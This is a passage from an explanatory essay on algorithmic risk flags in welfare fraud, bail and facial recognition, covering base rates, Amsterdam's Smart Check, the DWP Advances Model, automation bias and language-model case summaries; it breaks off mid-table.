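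The assumption that targets have equally many markers in both groups is doubtful, since heavy policing should give guilty people more markers too. Pollanen tries a version in which targets in the heavily policed group have about 10% more markers. Sensitivity in that group rises to 72%, and the PPV gap narrows from sixfold to fivefold. Even if the tool flagged every target in that group, its PPV would be only 17%, mainly because the false positive rate is 14.8%.

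The 11% is the PPV at one threshold, not a ceiling, and a stricter threshold could raise it. If the ten markers were independent and the tool flagged only people who had all ten, its PPV in the heavily policed group would be 96%, though it would catch just 2% of targets. In the model, the tool still separates targets from other people less well in the more heavily policed group at any threshold. The size of that difference depends on the 15% and 35%, which Pollanen chose for illustration.

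Pollanen's check on real data is weaker. Black defendants in the COMPAS data had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. That fits his model, but a difference in base rates could also produce a gap in false positive rates, by Chouldechova's identity. And if police watch one group more closely, they will re-arrest more of the people the tool flagged in that group, which makes its flags look more accurate than they are. Pollanen acknowledges that re-arrest may partly measure policing.

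### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few governments have tried as hard as Amsterdam to build a fair system or let outsiders see so much of the result. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). That year, the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

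Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each new welfare application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, send fewer people to investigators and be right more often.

The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about an applicant, so staff can see what raised the score. It used 15 facts, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided facts such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which staff had labelled "investigation-worthy",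 whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

A 15-member council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some of the facts it had planned to use, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that screening everyone with an algorithm was therefore disproportionate.

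The city tested the model on applications from the previous year, with no consequences for the applicants. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
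| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Innocent non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were targets. By Chouldechova's identity, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, almost exactly the gap in the table. The model also found a larger share of non-Dutch targets, but its higher PPV for that group cancelled out the effect on the false positive rate. The data can't show whether non-Dutch applications deserved investigation more often or whether staff had been quicker to label them that way.

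The city chose to equalise the last row of the table because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but it divides the number of wrongful flags by everyone in the group instead of only the innocent people. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37% chance of a flag, compared with 28% for an innocent Dutch one.

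By the city's measure, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

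To correct the model, the data scientists *reweighted* its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model had learned indirectly from the 15 facts. In testing, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and everyone else.

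The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August. The city had promised in the register that the model would bring more equal treatment on almost every sensitive characteristic and better judgment than a member of staff. But in the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was barely better, if at all, than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

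The excess of flags is easier to explain than the reversed bias. Targets were far more common in the training data than among real applicants, so the threshold was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. Chance may explain some of the reversal. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would mean wrongly flagging about 18 more women than men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A pilot of this size can't show whether a model is fair unless the bias is large.

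It is also unclear how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application in parallel. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison must use caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

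Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping Smart Check also meant going back to biased caseworkers. The city's own tests found that those caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, as the model did in the pilot. Bias was therefore a poor reason to prefer the caseworkers. The better reason was that Smart Check had not worked. It sent more people to investigators, who were hardly any more likely to find a problem.

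### What Britain measured and what it couldn't

The DWP has kept its Advances Model running despite similar evidence. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom-of-information request. Currie and Spring found that the department had refused to release it in response to two other requests.

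DWP published its next assessment itself, as *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to flag people in different groups and how likely those flags were to be right. A flag counts as right if an officer refused the payment. On both measures, a value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group (compared with) | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is right |
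|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness (those who don't) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was also 49 times as likely to flag people aged 66 and over, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, and few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

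The DWP's test for a good result is too easy to pass, because it only requires both numbers to be above 1 or both to be below it. The model fails this test for people aged 45 to 65 but passes it for couples, even though it flagged couples almost as often as single claimants and its flags on couples were right only a quarter as often. This suggests that it flagged couples far too often.

The nationality result shows the same conflict that arose over COMPAS. Flags were right about equally often for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model was fair by the standard of equal PPV, but it flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Amsterdam's measure, the share of a whole group wrongly flagged, would therefore have been at least 2.3 times as high for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. It would have been at least 2.8 times as high for people aged 55 to 65 as for those aged 35 to 44.

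The DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, though it promised to retrain the model. Its best argument is that a false flag does little harm, since officers approve the typical flagged loan only one day later than an unflagged one. That figure excludes honest people whose loans officers refused. The assessment counts those refusals as correct flags, so if officers were more willing to refuse foreigners, the model would look more accurate about foreigners than it was. The DWP doesn't tell officers the score or that the model flagged the case, which reduces the risk that they simply follow it but doesn't remove any prejudices of their own.

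Age is the only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act that the DWP measured. The DWP uses answers to its optional equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of a group respond, and too few of the people flagged had done so. It therefore has no results for ethnicity, sex, or combinations such as older women. It calls nationality unprotected, although the Act defines race to include nationality. It also published no false positive rates by group. It already sends officers a random sample of loans that the model rates as low-risk, and with a large enough sample it could estimate false positive rates for the characteristics it records.

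In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry into the model without taking action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says classified evidence satisfied the watchdog that the model doesn't use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. That may well be true, but it isn't enough to show that the model is fair, since Smart Check didn't use nationality either.

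### What an agency can do about unequal false flags

The case for keeping one threshold for everyone is strong. Two people with the same probability of fraud get the same treatment, and under the cost rule this also does the least total harm if the probabilities are right. However, innocent people in a group with a high base rate get more false flags, though this matters much less if a flag leads only to a phone call. The argument also fails if the same score means different probabilities in different groups, so the agency has to check the scores for each group.

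If an agency finds such a difference, it has a good reason to set separate thresholds. In Pollanen's example, five markers in the heavily policed group are weaker evidence than five in the other, so requiring more of them would treat people with the same risk the same way. An agency could also use separate thresholds to equalise false positive rates when the scores are accurate, but then it would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group. Either approach could be illegal. British law almost never allows an agency to justify treating someone worse because of their race or sex, though it is more flexible about age. American courts are also very strict about official decisions that depend on race. The agency would also need to know each person's group, and the DWP often doesn't have that information.

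Removing proxies, such as postcodes, avoids that legal problem and is easy to explain to the public. It works best on facts that reveal a person's background but do little to predict fraud. Once those are gone, the remaining facts usually reveal background and also help to predict fraud. For example, the number of past addresses a person has had may help to predict errors in a claim, but recent migrants may also have had more addresses. Removing this fact would make the system less accurate for everyone, and the agency would still need data on ethnicity or nationality to find out whether the change had helped.

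Choosing people at random gives every innocent person the same chance of a check, and it shows what the base rates are. But it takes far more checks than a targeted system to find the same number of targets. In the example of groups A and B, the system finds 360 of the 600 targets by flagging 720 people. Officers would have to check 12,000 people at random to find as many. Random selection also doesn't satisfy every standard of fairness, since 2% of the checks in group A would find a target, compared with 4% in group B. It is most useful as a small addition to a targeted system, to test the system's assumptions.

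The agency can also decide not to use a system. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that completely preventing discrimination in an algorithm is almost impossible, partly because you can only establish it after it has happened. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud instead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Both proposals could do more good than another fraud model, but some claims will still need checking, and somebody has to choose which ones. Until 2007, Amsterdam avoided this choice by visiting every applicant at home. Now its caseworkers are choosing again. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by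 June 2025.

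## What the officer is shown and what the officer does

Denise's officer saw a name, a score of 0.83 and the words "possible undeclared partner". Only about one in twelve files with such a score turns out to be fraudulent, but he had no way of knowing that. A score of 0.83 looks a lot like an 83% chance. The agency could have presented the same flag differently.

| Display | What appears on the screen | How an officer might misread it |
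|---|---|---|
| Label | High risk | She is probably committing fraud |
| Score | 0.83 | There is an 83% chance of fraud |
| Percentage | 8% | The system is wrong 8% of the time |
| Count | Of 100 people flagged like this, about 8 are targets | All 100 are equally likely to be targets |

A "high risk" label leaves out what the risk is being compared with. At COMPAS's error rates and a base rate of 3%, about 12% of the defendants it labels "high risk" would be arrested for violence, compared with about 2% of the others. The label is reasonable because the first group is about six times as likely to be arrested for violence, but a judge who reads it as "probably violent" would be wrong for about seven in eight of the defendants in that group.

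### Percentages, counts and odds

Most research on these displays comes from medicine, where the flag is a positive test and the target is a disease. It compares percentages with *natural frequencies*, which are whole-number counts within one group of people, like those in the earlier table of a million. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students fifteen problems on working out a PPV or a similar figure. The students got 22% right with percentages and 48% with counts, according to the literature review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023).

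The two psychologists also told 24 experienced physicians that 0.3% of people have bowel cancer, that a screening test detects half of the cancers, and that 3% of healthy people also test positive. When asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have cancer, the physicians gave answers from 1% to 99%. The correct answer is about 5%. Another 24 physicians got the same facts as counts, and 16 of them answered correctly. Hoffrage and colleagues (2015) describe the study in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*.

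The calculation is short when it uses counts. Of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, and 15 of them test positive. About 299 of the 9,970 people without cancer also test positive, so 15 of the roughly 314 positive tests are right. With percentages, it is easy to forget that the 50% is a share of 30 people and the 3% is a share of almost 10,000.

The benefit looks smaller in later work. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people solved such problems with counts and 4% with percentages. In the paper's own experiment, many participants who received counts turned them back into percentages and then got confused. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost 30% of participants interpreted a prenatal test correctly when they saw counts,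 and almost nobody did with percentages (phi 0.37 to 0.41, a moderate effect). Both groups rated the information about equally useful, so the people who misunderstood the percentages don't seem to have noticed their mistake.

Doctors showed the same false confidence in a study from November 2026. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems in percentages and asked how sure they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and confident mistakes outweighed confident correct answers. The physicians did not do better than the students by a statistically significant margin. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 junior physicians, but both groups were small.

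Counts also stop helping once there is a second check. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) had 329 students solve problems in two formats, in random order. One format used counts, and the other used odds and likelihood ratios, as in "a positive result makes infection eight times likelier" (strictly, it multiplies the odds by eight).

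| Problem | Correct with counts | Correct with odds |
|---|---:|---:|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests in a row | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with odds when there were two tests, because they only had to multiply by eight again. Even so, nine in ten got the answer wrong, and an officer faces the same problem when a second check confirms a flag. Students also thought the test was more accurate when they saw the odds, although it was the same test. An agency that tells its officers "this flag makes fraud 90 times more likely" could easily lead them to trust the flag too much.

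Practice may help a little. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (Pighin, Ghin and Tentori, 2026) reports an experiment with 256 laypeople in which working through more problems helped about as much as a short lesson.

All of these experiments asked people to calculate, and an officer shouldn't have to. The agency can do the calculation in advance, both for the flag alone and for a flag that has survived the second check, and show the results on the screen. The experiments provide little evidence on whether "8%" or "8 in 100" would lead to better decisions once officers are given the answer. The count is probably safer because it makes clear that the 8 are a share of the people flagged, while a bare percentage doesn't show what it is a percentage of.

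### A warning label for judges

Pollanen has drafted a label for American courts that would accompany every "high violence risk" flag. It would first state that the flag does not mean the defendant will be violent. It would then say that the flag is right about one time in nine (11%), assuming a likelihood ratio of about 4 and a base rate of about 3%. It would add that courts would have to detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence, and that 11% is well below "more likely than not".

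The line about nine detentions may be the most useful, because it describes the decision in front of the judge. The label would be better if it also gave the risk for defendants without a flag. A judge who knows only that the flag is usually wrong might ignore it, even though flagged defendants are more dangerous as a group than unflagged ones.

Its bigger weakness is that "one in nine" looks like a measurement. Across Pollanen's own ranges for likelihood ratios (2 to 6) and base rates (2% to 5%), the share of correct flags could be from 4% to 24%. A court should print its own figure or, if it has none, the range. Pollanen proposes the label without testing it on judges, so nobody knows how much it would change their decisions.

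### How often, and how sure

An officer needs to know how often flags like this one are right and how much evidence supports that figure. Suppose one agency has fully investigated 1,200 flags and found 96 frauds, while another has fully investigated 12 and found one. Both could tell their officers that about 8 in 100 flags are right. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6% to 9.7% for the first agency, and from under 2% to about 35% for the second.

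With the invented costs used earlier, a phone call is worthwhile above 4.8%. The officer at the first agency can therefore be confident that he should call. At the second agency, calling is still probably the best choice, but managers should investigate more flags before they base a policy on the figure.

A confidence interval only accounts for chance variation in the sample. The figure may also be out of date, or come from people unlike the person the officer is dealing with. Research cited by CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article, found that the best face recognition system of March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. The system's average error rate is therefore nearly useless for judging a match to an elderly woman from Ghana. The figure should also depend on the score,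 so a file that scored 0.99 shouldn't carry the same "8 in 100" as one that barely reached the threshold.

One sentence can give the officer the rate, the size of the sample and its date: "Of 1,200 people with similar scores whom we investigated last year, 96 were committing fraud." If nobody has investigated enough flags to know the rate, the screen should show that it is unknown, because an officer who sees no figure will probably assume an optimistic one.

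### When officials follow the machine

Better figures may do little to help an officer who has forty flags to clear. Researchers who studied cockpits were the first to worry about automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students watched gauges in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid caught 97% of the events that needed a response, while students with one caught only 59% of the events that the aid missed. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, these students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

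Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. With a correct rating, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. With a wrong one, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Doctors given only sound advice scored 85%, and those given advice with errors in half the cases scored 73%. The model is now old, but the lower score reflects the doctors' tendency to follow bad advice.

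Whether officials follow advice may also depend on whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people used a predicted performance score to help them make decisions about teachers' contracts. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the score no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, participants also showed *selective adherence*, following a score more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the score came from the algorithm or the human expert.

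A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful about discrimination. If so, that care could fade. Their finding on automation bias, that people trust an algorithm no more than a human expert, does not rule out that people trust both too much.

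The most hopeful evidence comes from child protection. Since 2016, hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when someone reports that a child may be in danger. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong data, which made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The tool had influenced the workers, but they went against it more often when the score was wrong, even when that required a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the workers also narrowed the racial gap in the share of reports investigated. That share would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children if the county had followed the score alone, but was 9 points higher with the workers deciding.

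The hotline workers could check the score against what the caller had told them and the family's history, which they could look up. But information alone isn't enough. The students in the flight simulator had reliable gauges, and Denise's officer had his colleague's note about the home visit, yet they either didn't look or didn't believe what they saw.

One remedy is to make the officer reach a view before seeing the flag. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that such measures, including asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. The DWP goes further by never telling officers that its Advances Model flagged a case.

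Never showing the officer the flag wastes evidence. In the example of a million people, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, which is stronger evidence than most officers could get from an hour with the file. But an officer who sees the flag first may find the file suspicious because of it, and then count the flag again as a separate reason for suspicion. It is better to record his opinion first, then show him the flag and let him revise it. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for decisions that can take away someone's income or home.

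### Judges with risk scores

Judges often depart from risk scores, but not necessarily for the better. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, their decisions changed only a little, and they drifted back towards their old habits. Pollanen suggests that judges may sense how uninformative the flags are, but habit would explain their behavior just as well. Alex Albright, who also studied Kentucky, found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk rating.

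The best test so far took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about 1,900 cases, researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the defendant's Public Safety Assessment. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the assessment didn't significantly improve decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judge with either the assessment or the language model they tried would have made the decisions worse.

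A trial in one county isn't conclusive, and this one could have missed a small benefit. But a large benefit would be surprising from a tool with a likelihood ratio of about 4. A judge who follows such a tool closely will detain many people needlessly, but would lose some modest information by ignoring it completely.

### Too many false alarms and too few targets

Officers can also trust flags too little. If eleven flags in twelve are wrong, an officer soon learns to expect the next one to be wrong. James Bliss and colleagues tested this in 1995 by giving people a demanding task and interrupting it with alarms, a known share of which were real. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to that share, so if a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to roughly a quarter.

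In the example of a million people, an officer who did this would act on about 900 of the 10,890 flags. If he picked them at random, he would find about 74 of the 1,000 targets, compared with 900 if he checked every flag. The PPV would stay at 8.3%, so he would gain no accuracy. He would do better if he could tell from the file which flags were worth his time, but he would then be making a second check, and the agency should test how good he is at it.

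Ignoring an alarm is often the right decision. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety warnings on their computers, many for good reasons. The danger is that people also ignore an important warning because it looks like all the others. An agency can reduce this danger by raising fewer flags and making the strongest ones look different.

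People also miss rare targets when no alarm has misled them. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

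Training doesn't remove the effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same 100 images as a separate set, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Searchers are partly right to want stronger evidence when targets are rare, because by Bayes' theorem the same evidence is then more likely to be a false alarm. But they can't judge well how much evidence to require without knowing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and Bayes' theorem doesn't justify giving up a search early. Airports therefore project images of fake weapons into some of the bags that screeners see, which makes targets less rare and shows who is missing them. Benefits and child-protection agencies could add test cases to officers' queues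 for the same purpose, including innocent files with alarming scores.

A flagging system changes where this problem occurs. In the example, one flagged person in twelve is a target, but only 100 of the 989,110 people without a flag are targets, or about one in 10,000. An officer who comes across one of those 100 during other work has good reason to expect nothing, and the missing flag seems to confirm that expectation.

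### Treating a face match as proof

Staff can act against the wrong person even when the software's alert is correct. In London, three Sainsbury's supermarket staff approached a shopper called Warren Rajah. One compared his face with her phone several times and nodded to her colleagues, and they told him to leave. Their facial recognition system had raised an alert about somebody else. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), Sainsbury's said the technology wasn't at fault and staff had approached the wrong person. If the company is right, the system's statistics would count the alert as correct. An agency that wants to know how often innocent people suffer has to track its officers' actions as well as its software's accuracy.

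British police make a similar comparison on a much larger scale. In *retrospective* facial recognition, they take an image from a crime scene, such as a still from a security camera, and search a database for similar faces. The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. An operator checks the matches the software returns and passes them to the investigating officers.

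CaraComp reports that police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. A search can return a possible match without finding the right person, so the 74% isn't a success rate. If the software confused two different people only once in a million comparisons, a search of 16.5 million records would return about 16 wrong matches. If the offender has never been in the database, every match is wrong.

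The operator's check is also less reliable than it sounds. David White and colleagues (2015) showed passport officers lists of eight similar faces chosen by software and asked whether the person they were looking for was among them. The officers were wrong about half of the time and did no better than students, though specialist examiners made far fewer mistakes. "Verified by an operator" often means only that the operator agreed that two photos look alike, but an investigator who receives such a match may well assume that someone has confirmed the suspect's identity.

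In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, the watchdog for police in England and Wales, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition searches. The inspection found that some investigators did not know that the results were intelligence rather than evidence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting against anyone. Others knew but didn't always look for enough corroboration. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that it led to what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

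The inspectors also found search images that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes matches less reliable. The software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so an investigator who skips the further enquiries puts those people at greater risk. Police also didn't always log their searches, which makes "a small number of cases" hard to interpret, because nobody can count wrongful suspicions that left no record.

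In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government had assured Parliament that a match is "only ever one piece of intelligence", but the inspectors found officers who had never learned this official rule. In August 2026, audits by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had already called for better training and for police to ensure staff understood their responsibilities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

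Training would help, and so would a better display. Each match could come with a warning that the person may only look like the suspect, the share of similar matches that later proved right, and a field where the investigator must record independent evidence before requesting an arrest. Almost any concrete evidence would be enough, such as a phone record or a witness who saw the suspect in person.

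The witness also has to be independent of the match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a poor image of the thief with an old driving licence photo of Williams. Detectives had then put his photo in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the thief only in the same footage.

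These facts are well established. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit's police chief admitted that the investigation had been sloppy. Williams also sued, alleging that the arrest had violated his constitutional rights, but no court ruled on that claim because the city settled in 2024. It agreed to pay $300,000 and to stop making arrests based only on a face match. It is less clear how far a face match caused a more recent wrongful arrest in Britain, that of an Asian man in January 2026. The criminal justice blogger Russell Webster, summarizing the parliamentary office's work, says only that retrospective facial recognition was "implicated" in the arrest.

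### Summaries written by language models

A language model that summarises a case file gives the officer a new kind of display, a few fluent paragraphs instead of a score. If he asks how likely fraud is, the model will usually give him a number, but he has no particular reason to believe it. A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% turn out to be targets. Calibration can be checked only by comparing the model's ratings with real outcomes.

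André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner made such a comparison in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024). They gave 17 language models descriptions of people based on American census records and asked, for example, whether each person's income was above a certain level. The models were fairly good at ranking people, but their probabilities were badly calibrated. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to give probabilities that were far too close to 0 or 1. Today's models are much more capable, and their calibration may be better. An agency would still have to test its own model on its own cases, because a model that is well calibrated about incomes could be badly calibrated about fraud.

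Base-rate neglect is harder for a model to avoid than bad arithmetic. A current model can apply Bayes' theorem if given the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, but Denise's file contains none of these. It contains a single claimant, a second name and a car, and a model that judges only how suspicious this looks will make the same mistake as the physicians who said 99%. The agency could include the base rate in the model's instructions, but it would do better to calculate the PPV from past investigations and have the software insert it into the summary, so that the model never has to estimate it.

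Models also differ greatly in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

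The 59% is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers, so a model that knows almost everything could have a high rate and still make few errors. The test also relies on the model's memory, whereas a summary relies on documents in front of it, so a model that guesses at obscure facts may still summarize a file faithfully. But case files are full of gaps. Denise's doesn't show who owns the car or where he sleeps, and a model that fills such a gap with a plausible guess could cost her the rent.

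Developers have some control over this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models guess partly because most tests reward it. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Net benefit uses the same weighting. An agency could test summaries this way, with a heavy penalty for any invented fact that counts against the claimant.

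A summary of Denise's file might read:

> This claimant may have an undeclared partner. Of 1,200 people with similar scores whom we investigated last year, 96 were committing fraud. Since March, the vehicle register has shown another person's car at this address. A visiting officer recently found one person living there (see visit note). The file does not show who uses the car or where that person lives, and nobody has asked the claimant. This flag justifies a phone call, but not stopping a payment.

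The language model would write only the middle of what the officer is shown. The figures come from the agency's records, and managers supply the last two sentences after comparing the PPV with the threshold for each action. The model should find the relevant documents, including those that help the claimant, and state what is missing from them. An agency can test this by giving the model old files in which a note like the one about the home visit settled the case, and counting how often the summary includes the note.

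## Explaining why someone was flagged

An officer and a flagged person need an explanation for different reasons. The officer has to judge whether this flag is one of the many wrong ones. Denise already knows that she lives alone, and she needs to know what made the agency think otherwise so she can dispute it. "There is a car in someone else's name at your address" would let her clear this up in one phone call, but it wouldn't show the officer whether she was honest.

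### What makes an explanation good

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the facts that produced the score, roughly as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) defines the term. A convincing explanation may not be faithful. If Denise's score was based on her surname, a sensible paragraph about the car would persuade most officers and still be false. Faithfulness is one of five qualities that an agency can test.

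| Quality | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The named facts really affected the score | Change a named fact and score the file again |
| Completeness | No important fact is missing | Change the facts it leaves out and see whether the score moves |
| Stability | Identical or nearly identical files get the same explanation | Run it twice, then on files with trivial differences |
| Intelligibility | The reader understands it without training | Ask readers to put it in their own words |
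| Usefulness | The reader does their own task better | Count the wrong flags that officers catch, or the errors that claimants find |

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a complete explanation must disclose the critical causes, but not every step of the calculation. Even then, a more complete explanation can be harder to understand. A list of all 15 facts in Amsterdam's Smart Check would be more complete than a list of three, but fewer applicants would understand it.

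Faithfulness also measures only how accurately an explanation describes the way the model produced a score. Denise is innocent, but even a perfectly faithful explanation of her 0.83 would show only why the model gave her that score.

### Three ways to explain one score

Suppose the model uses only two facts: whether someone claims as a single person or as part of a couple, and whether anyone outside the claim has a car registered at the address. It gives these scores, and the agency flags any claim that scores 0.80 or higher.

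| | No outsider's car | Outsider's car |
|---|---:|---:|
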